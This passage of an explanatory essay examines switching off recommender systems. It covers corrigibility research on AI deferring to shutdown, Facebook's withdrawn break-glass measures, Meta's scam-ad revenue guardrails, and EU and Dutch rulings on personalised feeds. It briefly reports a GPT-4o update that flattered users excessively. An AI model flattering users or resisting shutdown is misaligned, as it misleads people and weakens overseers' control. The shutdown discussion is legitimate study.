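Some researchers want a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the robot believes. *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Carey's argument that systems should obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an AI five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and the task last. It proves that this restores deference in one round of the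 game that Garber and colleagues devised.

A feature flag already gives engineers something like Carey's small module, since it can bypass a recommender whatever the model predicts, but it doesn't reduce c, the cost of switching off. Managers could also adopt a strict order of priorities themselves, so that they would stop the system for a serious enough harm without weighing that harm against c. This wouldn't reduce c either, and they would have to accept some shutdowns that cost more than they save.

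### When the company is part of the optimising system

All these calculations assume that the system stays off once switched off. Flint's definition of an optimising system in *The ground of optimization* (2020) helps explain why it might not. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed. One of his examples is a team building a house, because if someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because if something nudges it into a new orbit, it stays there.

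For Flint, the optimising system in this example includes the builders, the materials and the site. The imaginary shop's optimising system may likewise include its managers as well as its recommender. Suppose a manager switches the recommender off and sales fall below target. Staff send more promotional emails and put the most profitable products at the top of the home page. A few weeks later they turn the recommender back on, and sales return to the target. The off switch controlled only one part of a larger system that worked towards the same sales target.

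The prospect of such a recovery also makes the switch less valuable. In the main example, pressing it in the worst case avoids a harm of 40 at a cost of 10, a net gain of 30. If the company restarts the system halfway through the period, pressing the switch avoids a harm of only 20, and the net gain falls to 10. If the restart comes after a quarter of the period, the harm avoided is 10 and the net gain is zero. An overseer who expects an early restart may therefore decide not to press the switch.

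Flint also asks how easy it is to redirect an optimising system towards a different target. A small change to a robot's code might make it carry a vase to a different place. Making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells. A company with a recommender probably falls between the two. An engineer can redirect the recommender by changing a few ranking weights, but the sales target also appears in departmental budgets and managers' bonuses. If those stay the same, staff have a reason to adjust other settings until sales recover.

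Applying Flint's definition to a company requires some judgment. A sales target has no natural upper limit, although he allows for this in his example of a person trying to make money. A return to the target doesn't show that the recommender was harmful, since the shop might have restarted it because customers missed it. And every optimising system has a limit beyond which it can't recover, just as the builders couldn't finish the house if someone destroyed all their materials. An investigator would need to see what the staff did in the weeks after a shutdown to find out whether it had changed the whole system or only its software.

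## Why do companies leave switches unused, or reverse them?

Outsiders rarely see what staff do in the weeks after a company switches something off, but leaked Meta documents show this in detail for two episodes. In the first, Facebook withdrew most of its emergency measures after the 2020 US election, brought many back when rioters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and soon withdrew most of those again. In the second, Meta halved the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned advertisements, then disbanded the team responsible for the reduction, and most of the banned advertisements returned.

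### Sixty-three emergency changes

Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on protecting elections, prepared 63 break-glass measures for 2020. The fullest public account of them is a 122-page draft memo by staff of the January 6th Select Committee (2023), which investigated the Capitol attack for Congress. The committee didn't publish the memo with its final report, but the Washington Post obtained it and put it online, according to Hendrix (2023). The memo gives dates for 12 of the measures. Facebook gave the committee a list of all 63, but the list was still not public when Jackson (2024), who co-wrote the memo, published *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*.

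One employee called proportional demotion the most meaningful way Facebook had found to reduce hate speech. Under this method, software estimates the probability that a post breaks the rules, and Facebook lowers the post's ranking by the same percentage, so a post with a 60 per cent chance of being hate speech is demoted by 60 per cent.

Moving posts down the feed was useful because the software could identify few hateful posts with high confidence. At the setting Facebook used for automatic enforcement, 95 per cent of the posts it flagged were hateful, but it found only about 1 per cent of all hate speech. If users wrote 100,000 hateful posts, it would catch about 1,000 and wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones. To catch 10,000, Facebook would have needed a setting at which less than a quarter of the flagged posts were hateful, so the software would also have flagged more than 30,000 harmless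 ones. Deleting so many harmless posts would be hard to defend, but demoting them does less damage. The employee estimated that demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as Facebook's stricter penalties did.

Mark Zuckerberg had considered the idea in April 2020 and worried about its effect on "meaningful social interactions", one of Facebook's main measures of engagement. He eventually allowed it at full strength only in an emergency. Facebook introduced it at 25 per cent on 20 October and raised it to 100 per cent by 29 October.

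| Measure | Started | Withdrawn | Restored | Withdrawn again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional demotion | 20 Oct | 3 Dec | After 6 Jan | 25 Jan |
| No extra reach for posts from groups that Facebook wouldn't recommend | 20 Oct | 7 Dec | After 6 Jan | 5 Apr |
| Comment freeze in groups with many hateful or violent comments | Oct | 1 Dec | After 6 Jan | 29 Jan |
| No suggesting pages with low news-quality scores | 22 Oct | 10 Dec | After 6 Jan | 16 Feb |
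| Slower spread of links to unfamiliar websites | 9 Oct | 10 Dec | No | – |
| Demotion of posts containing phrases about voter fraud | 5 Nov | 30 Nov | 6 Jan, for new claims | 30 Jan |
| Demotion of people who repeatedly posted misinformation | 5 Nov | 3 Dec | 14 Jan | 29 Jan |
| Demotion of low-quality news, promotion of high-quality news | 7 Nov | 10 Dec | 13 Jan | 16 Feb |
| Demotion of posts at least 50% likely to be hate speech | 5 Nov | Weakened to 70% on 9 Dec | 6 Jan | Kept in modified form |
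| Demotion of political videos from low-quality news pages | 12 Oct | Never | – | – |
| No recommending political groups | 20 Oct | Never | – | – |
| No recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 Oct | Never | – | – |

Facebook withdrew eight of the 12 between 30 November and 10 December. It restored seven of those after the attack and had withdrawn all seven again by 5 April. According to the memo, Facebook made at least 34 withdrawals across the full list after the election. The number was up to 22 in an internal spreadsheet seen by the Associated Press, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection*.

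Some of the withdrawals were accidents. On 8 December an employee noted that three measures had been switched off too early through an "execution error". They were the comment freeze, the automatic closing of comment threads with a lot of violent incitement, and a block on groups adopting names that cast doubt on the election. The company decided not to turn them back on, because their absence was "not likely to be obvious" and restoring them wasn't "worth the risk".

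### Facebook's defence

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, answered critics in October 2021 in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021). He explained that the measures were temporary responses to specific signals, such as spikes in posts that users reported. Facebook turned some of them off "responsibly and gradually" as those signals returned to normal, and left many in place through Inauguration Day on 20 January. They were also a small part of a larger effort, in which Facebook had, for example, banned more than 890 militarised movements and stopped running political advertisements between election day and the inauguration. Rosen thought it absurd to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one of its many measures, and said that responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited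 them.

The dates in the memo partly support this. Facebook reduced several measures to 75, 50 and 25 per cent before ending them, and its metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by early December. It also extended several measures against incitement more than once. But the claim about Inauguration Day needs qualifying, because only four of the 12 measures were in force on 5 January, the day before the attack. Eleven were in force on 20 January, seven of them because Facebook had brought them back. Fortune (2021) reported that managers were still approving further measures, including limits on fast-spreading videos, at emergency meetings on the day of the attack, after rioters had entered the Capitol.

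Nobody can know whether keeping the measures would have made a difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Facebook said stricter controls before 6 January would not have helped.

### The limit on invitations

"Stop the Steal" was the slogan of people who believed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, and Facebook groups were the main way the movement grew on the site. The first group gained about 360,000 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it. By the end of November there had been 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them. In these groups, 0.3 per cent of members sent 30 per cent of the invitations.

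To address this, Facebook had cut the number of group invitations a user could send each day to 100 in mid-October, from a previous limit that may have been as high as 2,250. It withdrew the new limit on 16 December because of its effect on group growth, restored it after the attack, and later withdrew it again. In February 2021 the company's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups.

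An internal assessment that month found that the limit had reduced accepted invitations by 16 to 29 per cent, the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5 per cent, and the number of groups active each day by 1 to 2 per cent. It found no statistically significant effect on the outcomes the staff cared about most. The growth team therefore had a reasonable case, although an average across all groups could easily hide an effect on a few dangerous ones. The assessment also reported that the limit had stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the original Stop the Steal group on 4 November, and 250 the next day. Facebook carried out the assessment about two months after first withdrawing the limit, so the findings can't have been the reason for that decision.

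Facebook kept its bans on recommending new groups and political groups. Its own data supported this, since 14.6 per cent of the views of recommended political groups had gone to groups that it later removed for breaking its rules, compared with 0.8 per cent for other groups. But the committee's investigators concluded in Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation* that Stop the Steal had grown through mass invitations, not Facebook's recommendations. That may be partly because Facebook had already stopped recommending such groups in October. By mid-December, Facebook was still restricting recommendations but had lifted its restriction on the invitations that the organisers were using.

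### Scam advertisements and the 95 per cent threshold

The second episode concerns Meta's advertising engine. In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from the company's finance, safety, engineering and lobbying teams. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that banned advertisements, including those for scams and illegal gambling, would bring in 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

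Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1 per cent figure "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. According to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026), Meta security manager Rima Amin told a London conference in early 2026 that real scams might have accounted for 3 to 4 per cent of 2024 revenue, which is still $5 billion to $7 billion.

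According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the only options are to ban the advertiser or do nothing, this threshold makes sense when wrongly banning an honest business is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). That might be true of a small shop that would go bankrupt without its advertisements, but it is harder to believe when the alternative is a large fraud against pensioners. Meta could also be slow to act after it had identified a violation. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large ones could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

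For suspects below the threshold, Meta introduced penalty bids, which make it more expensive for them to win an auction. Suppose a suspected fraudster's advertisement scores $30 per thousand impressions and an honest rival's scores $24. The winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. A penalty that lowers the suspect's score could then have either of two effects:

| Penalty | Suspect's score | Winner | Meta receives |
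|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | Suspect | $24.00 |
| 10% | $27 | Suspect | $26.67 |
| 30% | $21 | Honest rival | $21.00 |

With the small penalty, users still see the scam and Meta earns more from it, whereas with the large one they see the honest advertisement and Meta earns less. The figures are invented, but the documents also describe a mixed result, in which Meta sold fewer scam advertisements and made more from each. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue overall. If so, Meta lost more revenue when honest advertisements replaced scams than it gained from the scams that remained. But the penalty blocks a scam only if another advertiser outbids it, so a fraudster who makes enough from each victim can pay the penalty and still advertise.

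### A limit on lost revenue

A revenue guardrail limits the revenue a safety action may cost. A February 2025 document stated that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15 per cent of Meta's total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisements also counted towards the limit, so if a quarter of the blocked revenue came from honest businesses, the team could remove only about $100 million of fraudulent advertising before it had to stop.

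Reuters also reported that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating public figures. The $135 million is less than 4 per cent of that. Stone replied that the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. A projection would estimate the likely cost of enforcement, and a team could exceed it without asking anyone. The manager's wording suggests a stricter limit, but the excerpts don't show how Meta would have treated an overrun.

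After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, Meta executives planned to slowly reduce the share of revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements, from 10.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, far less than the advertisements earned. According to one document, leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them. Stone denied that this was company policy.

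### Halved, paused and back again

Chinese companies can advertise on Facebook abroad even though China blocks the site. They spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024, and Meta calculated that 19 per cent of this came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a team that cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year.

Then, according to a document from late 2024, the team was "asked to pause" its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the banned share had risen back to about 16 per cent. One would expect this sort of recovery from an optimising system as Flint defines it.

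Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Meta had also blocked or removed 46 million advertisements from its Chinese partners in 18 months, and had reimposed the freeze on new agencies in late 2024 after half of the advertising from newly approved ones broke the rules. But the problem does not seem to have been temporary. In February 2025 managers gave up the aim of bringing Chinese advertisements up to the standard of the rest of the world, and decided only to keep China's share of the global harm steady. Stone explained this too as putting resources where the risk was highest.

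Ten percentage points of China's $18.4 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1 per cent of Meta's total revenue in 2024. That is more than seven times the 0.15 per cent in the guardrail document. The true loss would have been smaller, because other advertisers would have bought some of the vacant slots.

A smaller decision in May 2025 shows how staff weighed such losses. They found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month. Most of the spending came from protected accounts, whose suspect advertisements stay up until a person reviews them. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the spending, but wanted to check first that the staff responsible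 for advertising growth didn't object. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### When Taiwan raised the price

Meta could also have checked every advertiser's identity. According to the documents, this would have cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue, lost from advertisers who would fail or avoid the check. Staff thought Meta could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks, but its policy was to do so only where the law required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools.

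Taiwan made advertiser verification compulsory in 2024, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for not complying would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29 per cent in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reported that investment scams fell by 96 per cent, though it had also introduced other measures.

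A switch that covers only one country still allows the engine to spend the same budget in others. When an advertiser couldn't reach users in Taiwan, Meta's engine showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. The revenue and some of the harm moved to those countries, as a March 2025 document acknowledged.

In March 2026 Meta set a goal of earning 90 per cent of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent. PPC Land (2026) reported that the rest would come from low-risk businesses. When The Record asked why the goal wasn't 100 per cent, Meta said verification worked best as part of a risk-based approach.

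Legal and regulatory pressure on Meta has increased, with mixed results. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams, ruling that federal securities law barred the claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements. It wants Meta to give up its profits from them and accept a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). On 3 December the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from such advertisements, and suggested advertiser verification as one remedy (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta rejects the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6 per cent of worldwide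 turnover, which on 2024 revenue would be $9.9 billion, about ten times the most that Meta's staff had expected to pay.

### A reversal that users demanded

Users can also push a company to reverse a switch-off. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5, and removed an older one, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. It wanted to simplify a confusing menu, and GPT-5 had done better on OpenAI's own tests. But many users protested because they liked GPT-4o's warmer manner or had built their working habits around it. Within about a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and it returned within a week.

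OpenAI tried again in early 2026. It gave two weeks' notice and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure was low partly because free users could no longer choose the model. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. The models had overlapped for six months, so most people had had time to get used to GPT-4o's successors, which OpenAI had meanwhile made friendlier.

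OpenAI had acted more quickly in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. It began restoring the previous version within days. People already knew that version, so few had any reason to object.

### Money, politics and doubt

Revenue explains the advertising case best. Meta's staff recorded the cost of enforcement and cited it as a reason to do less. Taiwan is close to a test of this explanation, because Meta had the same software and the same uncertainty about advertisers before and after the law changed there. The law raised the cost of inaction, and within months Meta did what it had declined to do voluntarily. Revenue seems to have determined how fast Meta acted, but it was not the only consideration, since Meta accepted some losses from penalty bids and planned to accept more.

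The evidence from 2020 is different. Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked many of Facebook's documents, said that the company had turned its protections off to put growth ahead of safety. The invitation limit fits her account. But the committee's investigators, who had expected to find platforms holding back to protect their profits, wrote in Just Security that they found little direct evidence of this. People who wanted stronger action more often met political resistance. Facebook's leaders feared that Republicans would accuse them of bias, because rules against false claims about the election would have affected so many conservative politicians and news outlets.

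Companies also had sincere doubts about false positives. Proportional demotion reduces the reach of many harmless posts, and a company might reasonably accept that for six weeks but not permanently. Facebook's treatment of likely hate speech looks like a deliberate compromise, since in December it made the demotion permanent but raised the required confidence from 50 to 70 per cent. These doubts don't explain why Meta paused a team that was succeeding in China, or why it wanted to spare most of the $28 million in advertising that its own staff had found to break the rules. Meta could also have reduced the doubt by verifying advertisers, at a quoted price of at least $20 each.

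### Who could decide, and what they believed

At Facebook, the civic integrity team designed the emergency measures, but the public policy team, which also dealt with politicians, had final approval over its work. The January 6th Select Committee memo treats this division of authority as a main cause of the company's failures. On 2 December, while it was withdrawing the measures, Facebook announced that it was splitting up the civic integrity team, a change it had been planning for months. The head of News Feed wanted to keep the measure that slowed links to unfamiliar websites, but Facebook withdrew it anyway.

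Divided authority can explain delays and compromises better than it explains the final decisions. Zuckerberg had power over every team involved, and he personally considered both proportional demotion and the plan for scam advertisements. Twitter, which was organised differently, also relaxed its measures after the election. It had put click-through warnings on 456 tweets between 27 October and 7 November, and its staff estimated that the warnings prevented more than 304 million views. It stopped adding them once news organisations had declared Joe Biden the winner.

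The belief that the emergency was over fits the timing at both companies. On 7 December Facebook's security staff judged that the Stop the Steal protests were "losing momentum". When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company to keep its protections until Georgia's Senate elections on 5 January, its leaders answered that the measures were for national events that might overwhelm its normal processes. The same belief could also explain the second round of withdrawals, which mostly came after Biden had taken office. It does not explain the advertising case, where Meta's own figures showed that the problem was continuing.

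Facebook's managers may have sincerely believed, on poor evidence, that the danger had passed. They relied partly on the number of posts that users reported. But staff had already warned that the most worrying groups produced very few reports, probably because their members agreed with one another. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team, proposed a working group to study the flood of posts denying the election result. By his account, Rosen refused, saying that even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

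## Can courts, regulators and users switch off personalised ranking?

In both of these episodes Meta decided how long a protection would last, except where a law such as Taiwan's made delay expensive. Laws in the EU, China and some US states now give part of the decision about ranking to people outside the company. These laws mostly help individual users to leave a personalised feed, or require the company to reduce the risks of running one. Even the EU's law, the most detailed of them, contains no simple power to turn ranking off for everyone.

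### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Six parts of it matter most for a ranked feed:

| Article | Rule | Possible effect on a ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | Users can leave the feed without a struggle |
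| 27 | Explain the main ranking criteria, and make any choice of feed "directly and easily accessible" | Users can find the way out |
| 38 | Offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender (largest services only) | One user can leave |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them effectively (largest services only) | The company may have to redesign the feed for everyone |
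| 36 | Take measures against a serious threat in a crisis (largest services only) | Temporary changes for everyone |
| 70 | Obey interim measures while the European Commission investigates (largest services only) | Temporary changes for everyone |

Profiling means using software to evaluate a person from their data, for example to predict their interests. A platform that shows everyone in a country the same popular videos is still ranking videos, but it isn't profiling anyone. Article 38 therefore lets users opt out of personalised ranking, though not necessarily out of all ranking. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that Article 38 also covers advertisements, because a recommender selects those too. On that reading, users of the largest platforms could also turn off advertising based on profiling.

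Independent auditors check each year whether the largest platforms comply. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that the audits of Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although their users differ, and that the auditors overlooked how people experience the controls. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a chronological feed without checking whether users can find it.

Articles 34 and 35 go further, because they cover the design of the service itself. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, notes that companies trying to maximise engagement may make design choices that increase the risks. But the Board's report lists what platforms have tried without calling any of it good practice, so it gives companies little help in judging how much change is enough.

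The European Parliament traces Article 36 of the Digital Services Act to Russia's war in Ukraine and the manipulation of online information that came with it. According to *Art. 36 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, the Commission can require platforms to limit their contribution to a serious threat if the Board recommends it. The measures can include changes to algorithms and advertising systems, according to the recital, which the firm also reproduces. The platform chooses the measures, which last for up to three months, and the Commission can extend this period by three more. Article 36 is therefore a legal counterpart to Facebook's break-glass measures rather than a central off-switch.

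Prighter's *Article 70 Interim measures* says that in urgent cases the Commission can impose interim measures before it finishes an investigation, if users risk serious damage and the platform appears to have broken the law. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to do this to TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and that August it agreed to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The scheme was only weeks old, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, whereas personalised ranking has been central to TikTok for years.

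### China and the American states

China gave users a similar right earlier. Since March 2022, its rules have required companies to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. Unlike Article 38, the rules apply regardless of a company's size. A company can comply without providing an off switch, but if it provides one, it must stop the recommendations immediately when a user turns them off. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values", so the state still influences what users see without personalisation.

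New York and California have turned personalised ranking off by default for minors. In 2024 both states passed laws requiring platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an "addictive feed", defined broadly as one that recommends posts using data about the user or the user's device. New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issued final rules, and she published draft rules in September 2025.

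NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, soon challenged California's law on its members' behalf, and the dispute turned to whether ranking counts as speech under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as expression, but did not decide whether the same applies to algorithms that respond only to what users do. In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the restrictions on feeds against NetChoice's challenge and blocked only a rule about hiding the number of likes. It reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, which NetChoice couldn't establish for all its members at once. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases that November.

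American lawsuits over harm to minors have also led to changes, but not to ranking. Meta's settlement of August 2026 includes time limits, night-time restrictions on notifications and hidden like counts. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a professor of behavioural data science in Sydney, told Scimex (2026) that the settlement "changes how long the machine runs, not what it optimises for".

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

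The right to leave a ranked feed had its most detailed test in the Netherlands. Facebook and Instagram already offered a chronological feed, but the apps returned to the profiled one whenever a user closed them or moved to another section. In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and several other groups complained to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU. One of those groups, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), argued that the choice should be available where people start reading, such as the top of the feed, and that Meta couldn't expect them to search the settings for it.

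Bits of Freedom also tried to negotiate with Meta. When that failed, it asked the District Court of Amsterdam for an urgent order before the general election on 29 October (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). On 2 October the court gave Meta two weeks to make a user's choice of a non-profiled feed persist after they moved around the app or reopened it, and to make that choice directly and easily accessible in several places where it wasn't, including the Facebook home page and the Reels sections of both services. The court held that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. Its order covered only users in the Netherlands.

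Meta replied that the work would require radical changes to its platforms and take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to make the changes. Lawyers often make conflicting arguments in case one fails, so this is weak evidence of what Meta intended.

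| Date | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | Court orders the changes | 0 |
| 16 October | Original deadline | 14 |
| 28 October | Appeal court suspends the order until 31 December | 26 |
| 29 October | General election | 27 |
| 31 December | Suspension ends | 90 |
| 6 January 2026 | Meta makes the changes for about 96% of users | 96 |
| 10 March | Appeal court upholds the order and doubles the maximum penalty | 159 |
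| Mid-March | Meta's target date for the other 4% | About 165 |

Meta asked for a suspension until 31 January, but the judge granted one that ended a month earlier, according to EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025). She wanted the changes made as quickly as possible but also wanted them to last, and concluded that Meta's interest in having more time weighed more heavily for the moment.

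By the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It still disagreed with the finding, but said it would contest it later in full proceedings. The remaining dispute was mostly about urgency and money. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled that the case was still urgent after the election, because Bits of Freedom was trying to stop a continuing breach of the law.

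The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's complaints, that Instagram users might not realise that a small arrow beside "For you" led to other feeds, because it thought people would recognise a drop-down menu. Bits of Freedom also objected that users who chose a non-profiled feed lost some of the app's functions, but the court didn't rule on this because the organisation had not attached a claim to it. Users can therefore have a lasting, visible choice of feed and still lose functions when they use it.

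On 21 May Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Meta argues that the matter belongs to the Commission and other European-level regulators, not national courts. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how the rest of the EU applies Articles 27 and 38, while a ruling for Meta might let it restore the old version for Dutch users.

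### Six to twelve months, or three

Meta made the changes for most users in just over three months, about half the shortest time it had claimed to need. It had already undermined that estimate by requesting a suspension until 31 January, only four months after the order. Judges in later cases have good reason to ask for a detailed work plan when a platform estimates how long a change will take.

The gap doesn't prove that Meta misled the court. The company may have moved engineers from other projects once it faced a penalty, or found a simpler design. It also kept about 4 per cent of users on the old version while it fixed bugs. If Meta met its target for those users, the whole job took nearly five and a half months, close to six. The gap also doesn't show that two weeks would have been enough. The appeal court accepted that it had implicitly recognised the deadline as unrealistic when it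 suspended the order.

More importantly, the case is weak evidence of how long it would take to switch off personalised ranking, because Meta already had a chronological feed. It had to save users' choice of feed and show the option in more places, while the recommender kept running for everyone else. Other companies had done something similar. Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund, gave LinkedIn five out of five for letting users turn off personalisation temporarily or permanently.

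This override failed in its original purpose because people could not use it in time. The first deadline was 13 days before the election, but voters did not get the new controls until ten weeks after the election.

### When the penalty runs out

The district court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day, or part of a day, on which Meta failed to comply fully, up to a total of €5 million. If the penalty had run without interruption from the original deadline, Meta would have reached that limit after 50 days, on 5 December, a month before it made the changes. The appeal court thought the limit gave Meta too little incentive and raised it to €10 million, or 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million, which Meta would have taken 1,000 days to reach.

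A company that took six months would miss a two-week deadline by about 168 days. With no limit, it would owe €16.8 million. The amount would stop rising at €10 million under the higher limit and €5 million under the lower one.

Suppose complying would cost a platform €50,000 a day in lost advertising. Until the penalty reaches its €10 million limit, each day of delay saves €50,000 but adds €100,000 in penalties, so complying is cheaper. After that, delay adds no further penalty and still saves €50,000 a day. A platform that never complied would recover the full €10 million by day 200. The claimant could presumably return to court for a further penalty, and a company that openly defied a court would face other risks. But €10 million is less than half an hour of Meta's worldwide revenue, based on the third quarter of 2026.

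The remaining 4 per cent of users make it hard to say what Meta owed. The order demanded full compliance. If Meta was in breach from 1 January until mid-March, the penalty could have reached about €7.4 million, above the old limit but below the new one. If the changes of 6 January were enough, it was around half a million euros. The appeal judges observed that 4 per cent was still a significant number of people but didn't calculate the penalty.

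### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

A user's choice affects one feed, whereas the Commission can use Articles 34 and 35 to seek changes for everyone. It did so three times in 2026:

| Date | Service | Main concern | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Design that encourages compulsive use | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
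| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Design that encourages compulsive use | Changes to features such as infinite scroll and autoplay |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness or body image | Rank by what users say they want, not by signals such as viewing time |

All three findings are preliminary. The European Commission set out the February case in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). Its investigators thought TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls took too much time and skill to use. TikTok told The Journal that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

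Documents from American lawsuits help explain why the tools were weak. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that a senior TikTok executive was willing to accept a 5 per cent drop in the time that groups such as minors and excessive users spent on the app, and that product teams treated this as a guardrail. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok, so a tool that stayed within the guardrail could cut use by only about 12 minutes a day for someone at that threshold. In the company's tests, according to an expert for the plaintiffs, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Most of these documents reached the public through the plaintiffs, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full chance to present their own evidence.

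In July the Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations put users into "autopilot mode". Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission singled out infinite scroll and autoplay. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has disputed the idea behind such cases. He says it is controversial to call Instagram addictive, and distinguishes the everyday sense of the word from the clinical one.

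The November case deals most directly with the ranking itself. Officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They objected to the repetition, because several hundred dieting videos in a row may be harmful even if a single one is harmless.

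Suppose a teenager has told the app that she likes football and cooking, but she tends to watch sad videos to the end. The model predicts that she will finish 80 per cent of sad videos, 50 per cent of football videos and 40 per cent of cooking videos. The sad videos come first if the app ranks by expected viewing, but if it ranks only within the subjects she has chosen, they disappear and football comes first. Relying on chosen subjects has weaknesses too, since many people never state their interests and others forget to update them.

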